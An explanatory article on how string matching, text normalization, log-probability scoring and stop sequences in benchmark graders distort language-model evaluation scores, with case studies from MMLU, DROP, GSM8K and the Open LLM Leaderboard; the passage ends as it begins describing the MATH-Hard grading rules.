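# How String Matching and Text Normalization Distort AI Evaluation Results

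## How a grader turns text into a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions together with a rule for marking the replies. A benchmark may hold thousands of questions, and developers run it again on each new version of a model, so a program called the grader usually marks the replies. It compares each reply with the gold answer (the answer that the benchmark stores as correct) and marks it right or wrong. The published score is usually the percentage of replies marked right.

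That percentage depends partly on the grader, though readers tend to take it as a fact about the model. A person marking an exam accepts "18", "$18", "18.00" and "eighteen dollars", but a program accepts only the variants its author foresaw. If the author missed one, the run still finishes without an error and the score looks plausible.

### One answer from prompt to percentage

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps of basic calculation, according to EvalScope, a software package for testing models. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she earns per day, and the gold answer is the string "18".

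An evaluation harness is the software that puts this question to a model. According to *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, the harness builds a prompt from the question, sends it to the model, passes the raw reply through filters, scores the result against the gold answer and combines the scores.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A space commonly belongs to the token that follows it, so "A" and " A" can be two different tokens. The model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit or produces a stop sequence, a string that ends the reply. The choice of stop sequence affects the grade. A sample configuration for mathematics problems in lm-evaluation-harness' *custom metrics and filters* uses a line break, so if a model spreads its working over several lines,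 the grader receives only the first line.

(For multiple-choice questions the harness can skip the writing altogether. In log-probability scoring it computes how probable the model finds each option and takes the highest. Here too the exact tokens matter.)

Suppose the model replies: "She has 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 eggs left to sell. The answer is 18." The grader must extract the answer, usually with a regular expression (regex), which describes a text pattern. The first sample pattern in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* guide captures the run of digits, full stops and commas after the words "The answer is". It must allow full stops to match decimals, so here it captures "18.", including the full stop that ends the sentence. Another pattern on the same page requires the last captured character to be a digit, so it captures "18". Neither pattern matches "The answer is $18" or "so the answer is 18"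 with a lowercase "t". Another sample, which the guide labels "strict", matches any run of digits, and the first one in this reply is "16".

Next, the grader normalizes the text, rewriting it to remove unimportant differences. The exact-match metric in lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring & Metrics* can ignore case and punctuation, and it also accepts a list of other patterns to delete. The sample list contains the comma and the dollar sign, so "$1,080" becomes "1080". The grader then compares the result with the reference answer. If no rule removes a stray full stop, "18." doesn't match "18" and the model gets zero for a correct answer.

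A grader can also compare numbers instead of strings. A sample metric in lm-evaluation-harness converts both sides to numbers and accepts them if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, 0.01 in the example. Both "18." and "18.00" therefore count as 18. But Python, the language of the harness, cannot convert "1,080" to a number because of the comma. The sample code catches the resulting error and returns a score of zero without displaying a message, even if the answer is correct.

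Finally, the harness averages the scores over all questions. If the model answered each question several times, the harness first reduces those attempts to one value per question, by default keeping the first attempt. Since the harness keeps the raw replies, it can run several extraction rules over the same text. The guide's GSM8K example collects 64 replies per problem and scores them three ways: the first reply alone, a majority vote over all 64, and a majority vote over the first eight. Applying a different grader to stored replies is called re-scoring. It is a clean test of a grader because the model's text stays fixed, so any change in the score must come from the grading.

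### Canonicalization and its two errors

Most string-matching graders fit one formula. Let c be a function that takes a string and returns a standard form of it. The grader accepts an answer when

c(answer) = c(gold).

Canonicalization is the name for normalization with this aim, one standard form for every set of equivalent strings, so that equal meaning becomes equal text. The function c sorts all possible strings into groups, and the grader accepts exactly those answers that land in the gold answer's group. (Numerical tolerance does not fit the formula. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, yet 1.000 does not match 1.016, so no sorting into groups reproduces it.)

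If c puts equivalent strings in different groups, such as "eighteen" and the gold answer "18", the grader rejects a correct answer (a false negative). If c puts strings with different meanings in the same group, the grader accepts a wrong answer (a false positive).

Fixing one kind of error usually introduces the other. Suppose someone finds false negatives and adds a cleaning step h after the existing function c. Any two strings with c(x) = c(y) also have h(c(x)) = h(c(y)), so every pair that the old grader merged stays merged. The new step can only merge more strings, which removes false negatives and may add false positives. Fixing an existing false positive requires removing or changing an earlier step.

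### The SQuAD normalizer

A widely copied example of c comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. It tests reading comprehension with questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages, and the gold answers are stretches of text from those passages. Version 2.0 combines 100,000 such questions with more than 50,000 that look answerable but are not, where the correct response is to abstain.

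Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of the official scoring script. The script's normalizer lowercases the text, deletes every character on Python's standard list of punctuation marks, replaces the whole words "a", "an" and "the" with a space, and then removes extra white space. "The Eiffel Tower." becomes "eiffel tower". Because the normalizer removes punctuation before articles, "A.I." becomes "ai". If it removed articles first, it would delete the "A" and leave "i".

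The script can change a number's value by deleting the characters on its punctuation list. Without its full stop, "1.5" becomes "15" and would match a gold answer of "15". Similarly, "-5" becomes "5", "3/4" becomes "34", and "10%" becomes "10". The deletion is also useful in some cases, since it makes "$1,500" equal to "1500".

Python's punctuation list covers only the marks on an English keyboard, so the function removes the hyphen in "-5" but keeps the typographic minus sign in "−5". If the gold answer is "-5", it therefore wrongly accepts "5" and wrongly rejects "−5". The function also keeps curly apostrophes, so "don’t" does not match "don't".

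Deleting articles also turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin" and the answer "The" into an empty string, which is how the script represents abstention. The reply "The" therefore earns full marks on an unanswerable question. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, avoided this problem in their own scoring by recording abstentions before normalizing any text. They then checked 20,000 answers and found no misclassified abstentions.

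Removing punctuation from numbers probably causes few scoring errors on SQuAD itself, because a system that copies its answer from the passage also copies the punctuation and will seldom write "15" where the text has "1.5". The risk grows when people use such a normalizer on tasks where models calculate. A normalizer for DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, marked correct numbers wrong on a public leaderboard.

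Freely worded answers are the other difficulty. SQuAD stores several gold answers for many questions, and the script keeps the best match. A question scores 1 if the normalized answer equals any of the normalized gold answers and 0 otherwise, and the exact-match score is the average times 100. Sekharan and colleagues give an example from a passage on the travelling salesman problem. All three gold answers contain the phrase "round trip through all sites in Milan", and two of them add that the trip may not exceed 10 km. A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores 0. The script also computes F1, which gives partial credit. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Here the best gold answer has 15 words after normalization, the model's answer has 13, and they share eight, so the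 F1 is 16/28, or 0.57, which is still a poor score for a correct answer.

### Characters that look the same

The two minus signs are an example of a wider problem that comes from how computers store text. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software follows, assigns each character a number called a code point. The letter "a" is U+0061. A reader sees a glyph, the shape that a font draws, and glyphs and code points do not correspond one to one. The emoji of a woman juggling, with medium skin tone, is a single glyph made of five code points. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, gave three text-analysis programs a short sentence containing emojis and look-alike letters. A person would count eight words and symbols in it, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13.

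Conversely, one visible character can have several encodings. "Å" can be a single code point, or a plain "A" followed by a code point for the ring. The two look the same to a reader, but they are unequal in a string comparison. Unicode normalization is designed to fix this. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. NFD splits characters into their parts, and NFC splits them, then recombines them where possible. NFKD and NFKC do the same, but also replace stylistic variants, such as superscripts and ligatures, with ordinary characters.

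| Text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å | A + ring | Å | A + ring | Å |
| ⁵ (superscript five) | ⁵ | ⁵ | 5 | 5 |
| ſ̣ (long s, dot below) | ſ + dot | ſ + dot | s + dot | ṣ |
| а (Cyrillic) | а | а | а | а |

NFC is the safe choice for a grader because it changes how text is encoded but not how it looks. For this reason, Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, consider it likely to suit most research uses. NFKC and NFKD can change the meaning of text, such as by turning "2⁵", which is 32, into "25". The Unicode Consortium warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". They also don't always make equivalent answers match. NFKC converts the single character "¼" into a 1, a special fraction slash and a 4, which still differs from "1/4" typed on a keyboard.

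As the last row of the table shows, none of the four forms merges look-alike characters (homoglyphs) from different scripts. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) looks exactly like the Latin "a" (U+0061) in most fonts, but the forms merge different encodings of the same character, and Unicode treats these as two characters. (The ohm sign and the Greek capital omega do merge, because Unicode defines the ohm sign as a duplicate of the omega.) The word "paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters therefore doesn't match the all-Latin "paypal" under any of the forms.

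Merging homoglyphs takes a separate function. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2021) defines one called the skeleton, which converts a string to NFD, replaces each character with a standard representative of the characters it resembles, and applies NFD again. Two strings count as confusable when skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). This is the same formula as canonicalization, with visual resemblance in place of meaning, and it has a corresponding weakness. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, the function groups all three together, even when X and Z are easy to tell apart. The standard allows the test to be too inclusive at times because measuring how closely each pair matches would take far more computation.

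### From wrong verdicts to wrong rankings

How much do these errors move a score? Let p be a model's true accuracy, β the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the grader rejects) and α the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Of the correct answers, a fraction 1 − β survive. Of the wrong ones, a fraction α slip through. So

observed accuracy = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

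Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the same expression for automatic scoring of model replies and traces it to epidemiology. There, a medical test that errs more often in one patient group than in another distorts the comparison between the groups, a problem Irwin Bross wrote about in 1954.

The two errors move the score in opposite directions and can cancel, so a score that looks right is weak evidence that the grader works. Suppose 80% of answers are correct (p = 80%), and the grader rejects 5% of the correct answers (β = 5%) and accepts 20% of the wrong ones (α = 20%). Each error then affects 4% of all answers, so the observed score is exactly 80% even though 8% of the verdicts are wrong.

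Rearranged, the formula reads α + (1 − α − β)p, which is a straight line in p. If two models face the same α and β, and the two rates add up to less than 1, the better model still comes out ahead. The gap between them shrinks, and every score may be off by many points, but the order holds. That protection disappears when the rates differ between models. Take a grader that never accepts a wrong answer, so α = 0:

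| | True accuracy | Score if β = 15% for both | Own β | Score with own β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 68.0% | 15% | 68.0% |
| Model B | 72% | 61.2% | 2% | 70.6% |

In this example, Model A's true accuracy is eight points higher than Model B's. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, Model A's measured lead is 6.8 points. With unequal error rates, Model A trails by 2.6 points, only because Model B writes its answers in a format that the extraction rule recognizes. The order flips once the grader marks more than about 11.8% of Model A's correct answers as wrong.

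We should expect string matching to misgrade some models more often than others, because models format their answers differently. One model might end with "The answer is 18", while another puts the number in bold or in a LaTeX box. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models (2023)* compared exact matching with human grading and found that matching severely underestimated the models, mostly because it missed correct answers that were phrased differently.

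There is also evidence that string matching changes how real systems rank, though it is less consistent than the arithmetic might suggest. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation (2023)* scored five question-answering systems by string matching and by hand. On the Natural Questions benchmark, one system came last under string matching with 50.7%, but third under human marking with 70.3%. Another went from fourth with 57.9% to last with 63.0%. If the human verdicts are right, matching rejected at least 28% of the first system's correct answers and at least 8% of the second's. On TriviaQA, both methods ranked the five systems in the same order.

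On 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, Sekharan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match, 86.66 to 85.21. They then had a model judge (a language model used as a grader) review the non-matching answers to answerable questions, 888 from Claude and 599 from Gemini, and rate from 0 to 1 how closely each agreed in meaning with the gold answers. With that credit added, Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67, but much of the credit was partial. If only ratings of 0.95 or higher count, and count as fully correct, Gemini leads by 89.13 to 88.36, based on their figures. Exact match lowered Claude's score more than Gemini's under both methods, but whether it changed which model led depends on how closely an answer must agree with the gold answers to earn credit.

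A grader's overall accuracy does not reveal this kind of problem. Crayton studied an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in replies to questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under six different prompts. The scorer did well on a balanced sample of 288 replies, with an F1 (a summary of how well its labels agree with a reference) of 0.916. However, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 replies per prompt, those rates are rough, and a statistical test could not rule out that they were all equal. A second check used 300 matched cases to compare a prompt expressing certainty with a neutral one. By the scorer's labels, the certain prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points, but by the reference labels the rise was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reference labels came from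 a language model, so the check shows that two automatic graders disagree but not how accurate either one is.

In principle one can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p:

p = (observed accuracy − α) / (1 − α − β).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* describes it for model judges. For Model A it gives 68.0 / 0.85, which is 80%. α and β are hard to obtain because someone has to mark a sample of replies reliably, and each model needs its own sample because the rates differ between models. Small samples give imprecise estimates. When Crayton applied the correction to another pair of prompts, with 48 marked replies for each, the estimated difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

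## MMLU: three ways to read the same multiple-choice answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of freely worded answers because every question has a fixed list of options. But the evaluation harness still has to work out which option the model chose, and it can do that in several ways. In 2023, one model's MMLU score varied by almost 15 points depending on the method.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Meta had published MMLU scores for its LLaMA family of language models. Hugging Face also tested LLaMA for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. LLaMA was the top model there at the time, but users noticed that its MMLU score was far lower than the one in Meta's paper.

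Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. The leaderboard ran lm-evaluation-harness, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Stanford's harness, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), contained a third version of the test. Hugging Face ran all three versions on the same models.

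### One question, three readings

One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option, A, is "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". Option D is "It reduced global use of the US dollar". All three versions prompt the model with five solved examples, then the question and its options, and finally "Answer:". They differ in what they do next.

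The Berkeley code compares the log-probabilities of only the tokens for A, B, C and D, even if another token is more probable. In Hugging Face's illustration, the most probable next token is "Zygote", but the model still gets the point because the correct letter ranks highest of the four.

HELM makes the model write its answer and compares the result with the gold letter, so "Zygote" scores zero. This test is stricter because the model has to know the answer and also reply with a letter.

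The January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers. Hugging Face describes each answer as the letter followed by its text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the harness's developers, describes it as the text without the letter. Either way, the model has to predict about a dozen tokens for option A, compared with one in the other two versions.

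To find the probability of a whole answer, the harness multiplies together the probability of each token given everything before it. In practice it adds logarithms, which avoids extremely small numbers. For a prompt x and an answer y made of m tokens,

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

### Adjusting for length

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to get higher sums. Length normalization is meant to correct this by dividing the sum by the answer's length. Suppose each word in the two options above is one token, and the model gives every token of option A a probability of 0.5 and every token of option D 0.4.

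| Score | A (12 tokens, 71 bytes) | D (8 tokens, 38 bytes) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −8.32 | −7.33 | D |
| Sum divided by tokens | −0.69 | −0.92 | A |
| Sum divided by bytes | −0.117 | −0.193 | A |

The plain sum picks the wrong answer only because D is shorter. (A byte is one character in plain English text.)

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains why its harness divides an answer's log-probability by its length in bytes and not in tokens. Dividing by tokens would give different scores to two models that assign the same probability to every string but split the strings into different numbers of tokens. The harness reports accuracy under the plain sum of log-probabilities as "acc" and under the byte-based score as "acc_norm". Another method subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the answer without the question. This measures how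 much the question raises the answer's probability, but it takes an extra run of the model.

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often overcorrects, creating a bias toward longer answers. This is probably because the later words of a long answer are easy to predict from its beginning, which raises the average. Oostermeijer's alternative computes the probability of each option given an explicit assumption about typical answer length. It showed less length bias than either the plain sum or the normalized score, and it needs no extra runs.

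These choices can determine a study's conclusion. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, before and after compressing it to 4-bit precision. They used 2,000 questions that ask for the correct answer over a made-up one. When they scored the answer texts by average log-probability, compression appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points. When they summed the log-probabilities instead, the rise was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When they scored the answer letters, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. Letters avoid the length problem because each is one token long, but small models often favor a particular letter or position. Averaging over two orders of the options reduced the fall to 7.3 points.

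### The scores

Hugging Face's comparison gave these results, in percent. The number in most model names is how many billions of parameters (adjustable values) the model has.

| Model | Berkeley (letter probabilities) | HELM (written letter) | Harness, January 2023 (whole answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
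| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the Berkeley code and by 6.6 with HELM, but trails it by 3.9 with the harness. Scoring whole answers instead of letters lowered the results of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest. The bottom three models did little better than guessing when scored on letters, but all reached at least 33% when scored on whole answers.

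Weak models seem to have trouble with the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, without listing the options in the prompt, and 26.5% when they listed the options and compared letters. They found from the model's output that it was failing to follow the lettered format. GPT-NeoX's developers at EleutherAI remark that if letters had been the norm, they might have wrongly concluded that their training data was bad. Stronger models can do better with letters. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer texts and 72.4% with letters.

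Hugging Face's comparison did not isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the prompts also differed. For example, HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness left out the line naming the subject. The order of the five examples could also vary, which Hugging Face did not investigate. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tried five orders of the same five examples with Qwen3-8B, the model's score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

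Biderman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the MMLU prompt the same, with no examples, and changing only the strings whose probabilities they compared. Switching from answer texts to letters raised Mistral-7B's score from 48.3% to 58.6% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 29.1% to 25.4%. The scoring method alone can therefore change a score by ten points, and the direction depends on the model.

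A contributor with the username ollmer led the work to make the harness's MMLU test follow the Berkeley method and match its scores. Hugging Face then began re-running every model on the leaderboard. According to the harness's documentation, *LM Evaluation Harness*, users can now try different formats, including generated answers, when they start a run.

Letter probabilities and written letters agreed to within 2.4 points for all eight models in 2023, but they can differ by much more. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. It scored 77.2% when it wrote its answer without examples, 75.2% when it wrote its answer after five examples, and 75.8% when Verma compared letter probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples. Verma then put the prompt into a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and compared letter probabilities at the start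 of the reply. The score fell to 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. Letter probabilities at that position are a poor guide to the model's answer if it tends to begin its reply with something other than the letter.

Scores from written answers and from letter probabilities under a chat template differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma did not establish why the gaps were so different, so there is no standard correction to subtract.

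### The space after "Answer:"

Two harnesses that both compare letter probabilities can still disagree about a single space. In "Answer: D", the space can belong to the prompt or to the answer. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" and " D" are separate tokens with different ID numbers:

| Where the space goes | Tokens at the end of the prompt | Token to score |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | "Answer", ":", " " | "D" (ID 35) |
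| In the answer | "Answer", ":" | " D" (ID 423) |

Both conventions are in use, and there is a reason for each. The token "D" also labels the option in the list above, so the model can match the two. But a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the end of the complete string "Answer: D" into ":" and " D", which is the sequence the model will usually have seen in training.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested how much the placement of the space matters. It ran 15 open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU and five other multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. For each question, it took the letter with the highest probability, once with the space in the prompt and once with the space in the answer.

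On MMLU, putting the space in the answer raised the accuracy of all 15 models, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Mistral 7B to 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain was statistically significant for 13 of them, including GPT Neo 2.7B, which rose from 23.7% to 24.4% but was still no better than guessing. Accuracy also rose on average across the other datasets, and the study reports a gain of 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

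The change was enough to put a different model in first place on MMLU:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

Both leads are small. With 14,042 questions, a score near 82% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. These results are therefore better evidence that close rankings are fragile than that either model is better. The gain on HellaSwag is far too large to be due to chance.

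The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. The study sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

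Putting the space in the answer reduced this error for 12 of the 15 models on MMLU. For Gemma 3 4B, the error fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points. It rose for the other three models, most clearly for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, where it went from 3.91 to 4.87.

When the study labeled the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D for Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 62.21% under both conventions. The difference disappeared because the tokenizer always splits " 3" into a space and a "3", so both conventions produce the same token sequence and score the same final token.

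The study also put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the labels matched the answer " D". If matching the labels were important, this should have raised accuracy, but accuracy was 63.25%, slightly below the 63.93% with the ordinary list.

Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the gain from 2.46 points to 0.47, which was no longer statistically significant. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually settled on an option, and one letter is probably much more likely than the others whichever form the grader reads. Without reasoning, the options are often close in probability, and a small shift can change which one ranks first. With five solved examples, the gain was still 1.88 points.

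*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still describes reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D after "Answer:" as the standard protocol, so the issue remains current. lm-evaluation-harness largely avoids the problem by moving any space at the end of a prompt to the start of the answer.

Another approach is to count the answer both with and without a leading space. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for checking statements about images, adds up the probabilities of several versions of "True", with and without a leading space, and does the same for "False". Doing this for answer letters would give D the combined probability of "D" and " D". It would not help if the prompt already ended in a space, or if the model tended to begin its answer with "The answer is".

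### Is the highest score the right one?

*Mind the Gap* recommends putting the space in the answer because this gives higher accuracy and usually better calibration. Higher accuracy is a sound reason here because, under either convention, the grader picks exactly one of four letters without looking at the gold answer. It therefore has little room to raise scores by accepting wrong answers, which is the usual risk in choosing a grader for its higher scores. If one convention is right more often across thousands of questions and 15 models, it is recovering more of the models' knowledge.

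The same rule doesn't settle whether to use letters, whole answers or written replies. Hugging Face considered choosing the method with the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It said this would favor the Berkeley code, though HELM is slightly ahead in its own table, at 42.6% to 42.3%. With either method, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B would score close to chance, even though their scores on whole answers show they know more.

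Hugging Face also worried that comparing four letters helps weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply. A model may be able to pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a large gap of this kind on questions whose correct answer had changed over time. Given a prompt that began with a date, four models assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 61% to 81% of cases. When they wrote freely, they named the new answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

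The right method depends on what the score is for. Biderman and colleagues consider written answers closer to how people use chatbots, and probabilities more informative for models that are small or not trained to follow instructions. Comparing the probabilities of the answer choices can show that a model has some knowledge of a subject, but it is weak evidence that a user who asks a question will get the right answer.

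### Models that expose no probabilities

Outsiders can score many commercial models only on their written answers. They can reach these models only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, and many APIs don't provide the probabilities. *Mind the Gap* tested only open-weight models for this reason, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) left GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison of probability-based and written scoring on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test.

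*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes a leaderboard from Stanford's HELM team that graded only the letter each model wrote, because many APIs, including the one for Anthropic's Claude 3, gave no token probabilities. Grading written letters avoids the problem of where to put the space, since the model chooses its own tokens and the grader can delete any space before the letter.

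But the grader now has to find the letter in the reply. Claude 3 answered in complete sentences despite seeing five examples with single letters, so Mai and Liang added "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt. That fixed the format, but Claude 3 no longer received the same prompt as the other models.

Their scores were often close to the developers' published scores, but some were up to five points lower. GPT-4 got 82.4%, against a published 86.4%, and Claude 2.1 got 73.5%, against 78.5%. Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, got 79.3%, against 79.5%. Developers had used different prompts and sometimes internal versions of their models, so the scoring method may explain little of these gaps. Outsiders cannot determine how much it explains without the developers' prompts, code and raw replies.

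## Numbers and formulas marked wrong on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face published the raw replies behind the scores on its Open LLM Leaderboard, so anyone could check a score against what the model had written. The replies helped users and staff trace two serious grading errors, one on the reading test DROP in 2023 and one on the mathematics test MATH-Hard in 2024. In both cases the grader rejected many correct answers, and rejected far more of them for some models than for others.

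### DROP: why "10" did not match "10"

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) asks questions that require sorting, counting or arithmetic based on a passage of text. Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard together with GSM8K and Winogrande. Three weeks later, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post reported that most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100, however well they did on other benchmarks. Models that do well on other benchmarks usually do well on a new one too, but only a few followed that pattern on DROP.

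The normalizer was part of the cause. In one example, the gold answer was "10". The model replied with "10", two line breaks and the start of a new passage, "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The grader applied the same steps to both texts. The table shows how each step changed the start of the reply, with ⏎ for a line break.

| Step | Model's reply | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
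| Split at spaces and hyphens | 10⏎⏎Passage: | 10 |
| Delete punctuation | 10⏎⏎Passage | 10 |
| Convert numbers to decimal form | 10⏎⏎Passage | 10.0 |
| Lowercase, drop articles, tidy white space | 10 passage | 10.0 |

The splitting step ignores line breaks, so the model's "10" stays attached to the word "Passage". The number step, which makes "10" and "10.0" count as the same answer, changes the gold answer to "10.0" but leaves the reply unchanged because "10⏎⏎Passage" is not a number. The last step replaces the line breaks with a space, which separates "10" from "Passage" too late for the number step to convert it. The grader then looks for shared words, finds no "10.0" in the reply and gives an F1 of zero.

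The two answers would have matched without the number step. Because this step comes in the middle of the normalizer, it can separate strings that would otherwise have ended up the same.

Cleaning up the white space first would have let the answer match, but the score would still have been low because of all the text after the answer. The cleaned reply has eight words and the gold answer has one, which also appears in the reply, so the F1 would be 2/9, or about 0.22.

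### The full stop as a stop sequence

The harness used "." as the stop sequence, so every reply ended at its first full stop. If the answer was 12.25, the model could write only "12". Hugging Face and the team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring model outputs, examined the replies of five models and found that none had got any decimal answer right.

The same stop sequence penalized models for closely following the pattern of the prompt, which contained several solved examples in a row. A strong model gave its answer, left a blank line and began a plausible next example, and the harness stopped it only at the first full stop in that invented text. The extra words counted as part of the answer and lowered the F1 score. A model that wrote "10." would have stopped immediately and avoided this penalty.

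Hugging Face tested this explanation by cutting each stored reply at its first line break and scoring it again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But re-scoring could not restore the digits after a decimal point, because the models had never generated them.

Those examples needed new replies. In 10% of cases, the gold answer was a decimal and the model's reply was right until it broke off. Of the remaining replies, 40% ended in a number that the stop sequence might have cut short. Together these make up 46% of the examples. Counting normalization errors too, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half. The previous full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, added up across all processors, much of it for DROP.

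Before spending that much again, Hugging Face wanted to be sure that the code was right. It reviewed the code with EleutherAI and found that the harness followed the official DROP code very closely, so there was no correct version to go back to. The official rules had been in use for a couple of years and probably caused less trouble with systems that returned only an answer. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version of the scoring.

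### GSM8K and the colon

GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, also had a stop sequence problem. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the test ended replies at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. A reply that began "Let's work through this step by step:" would end there, before any numbers. Some models, mostly from 01.AI, scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason but later got decent scores on much harder math.

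The developers' own figures sometimes showed how large the leaderboard's errors were. The forum thread *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard* compares the WizardMath models' leaderboard scores of 2 to 12 with those in the developers' paper, which reports 64 for the 13B version and 81 for the 70B version. In some of the failed examples, the stored reply broke off before the answer.

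Hugging Face did correct some GSM8K scores. When Weyaxi asked in *About GSM8K Scores* why some had suddenly risen, a maintainer answered that a bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low and that the team was rerunning the test on them.

In *GSM8K*, DavidGF found that a model scored significantly lower with the leaderboard's version of the harness than with the newest one. A maintainer explained that the leaderboard's version was a year old and had different normalization and stop sequences. The team kept it to test every model under strictly comparable conditions, even if they weren't the best possible ones.

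But identical conditions keep a ranking fair only if the grader's error rates are also the same for every model. If the evaluation cuts off each reply at a colon, a wordy model can lose its entire score, while a terse one loses almost nothing.

### MATH-Hard and the required sentence

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones. One of them, MATH-Hard, consists of the 1,324 most difficult problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students. Many of the answers are formulas, intervals or sets, which are harder for a program to compare than whole numbers.

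The leaderboard took its rules from the paper on Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. A model had to end its reply with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt included solved examples that used this format. The grader extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], used the Python algebra library SymPy to convert it to a mathematical expression, and compared the result with the gold answer.

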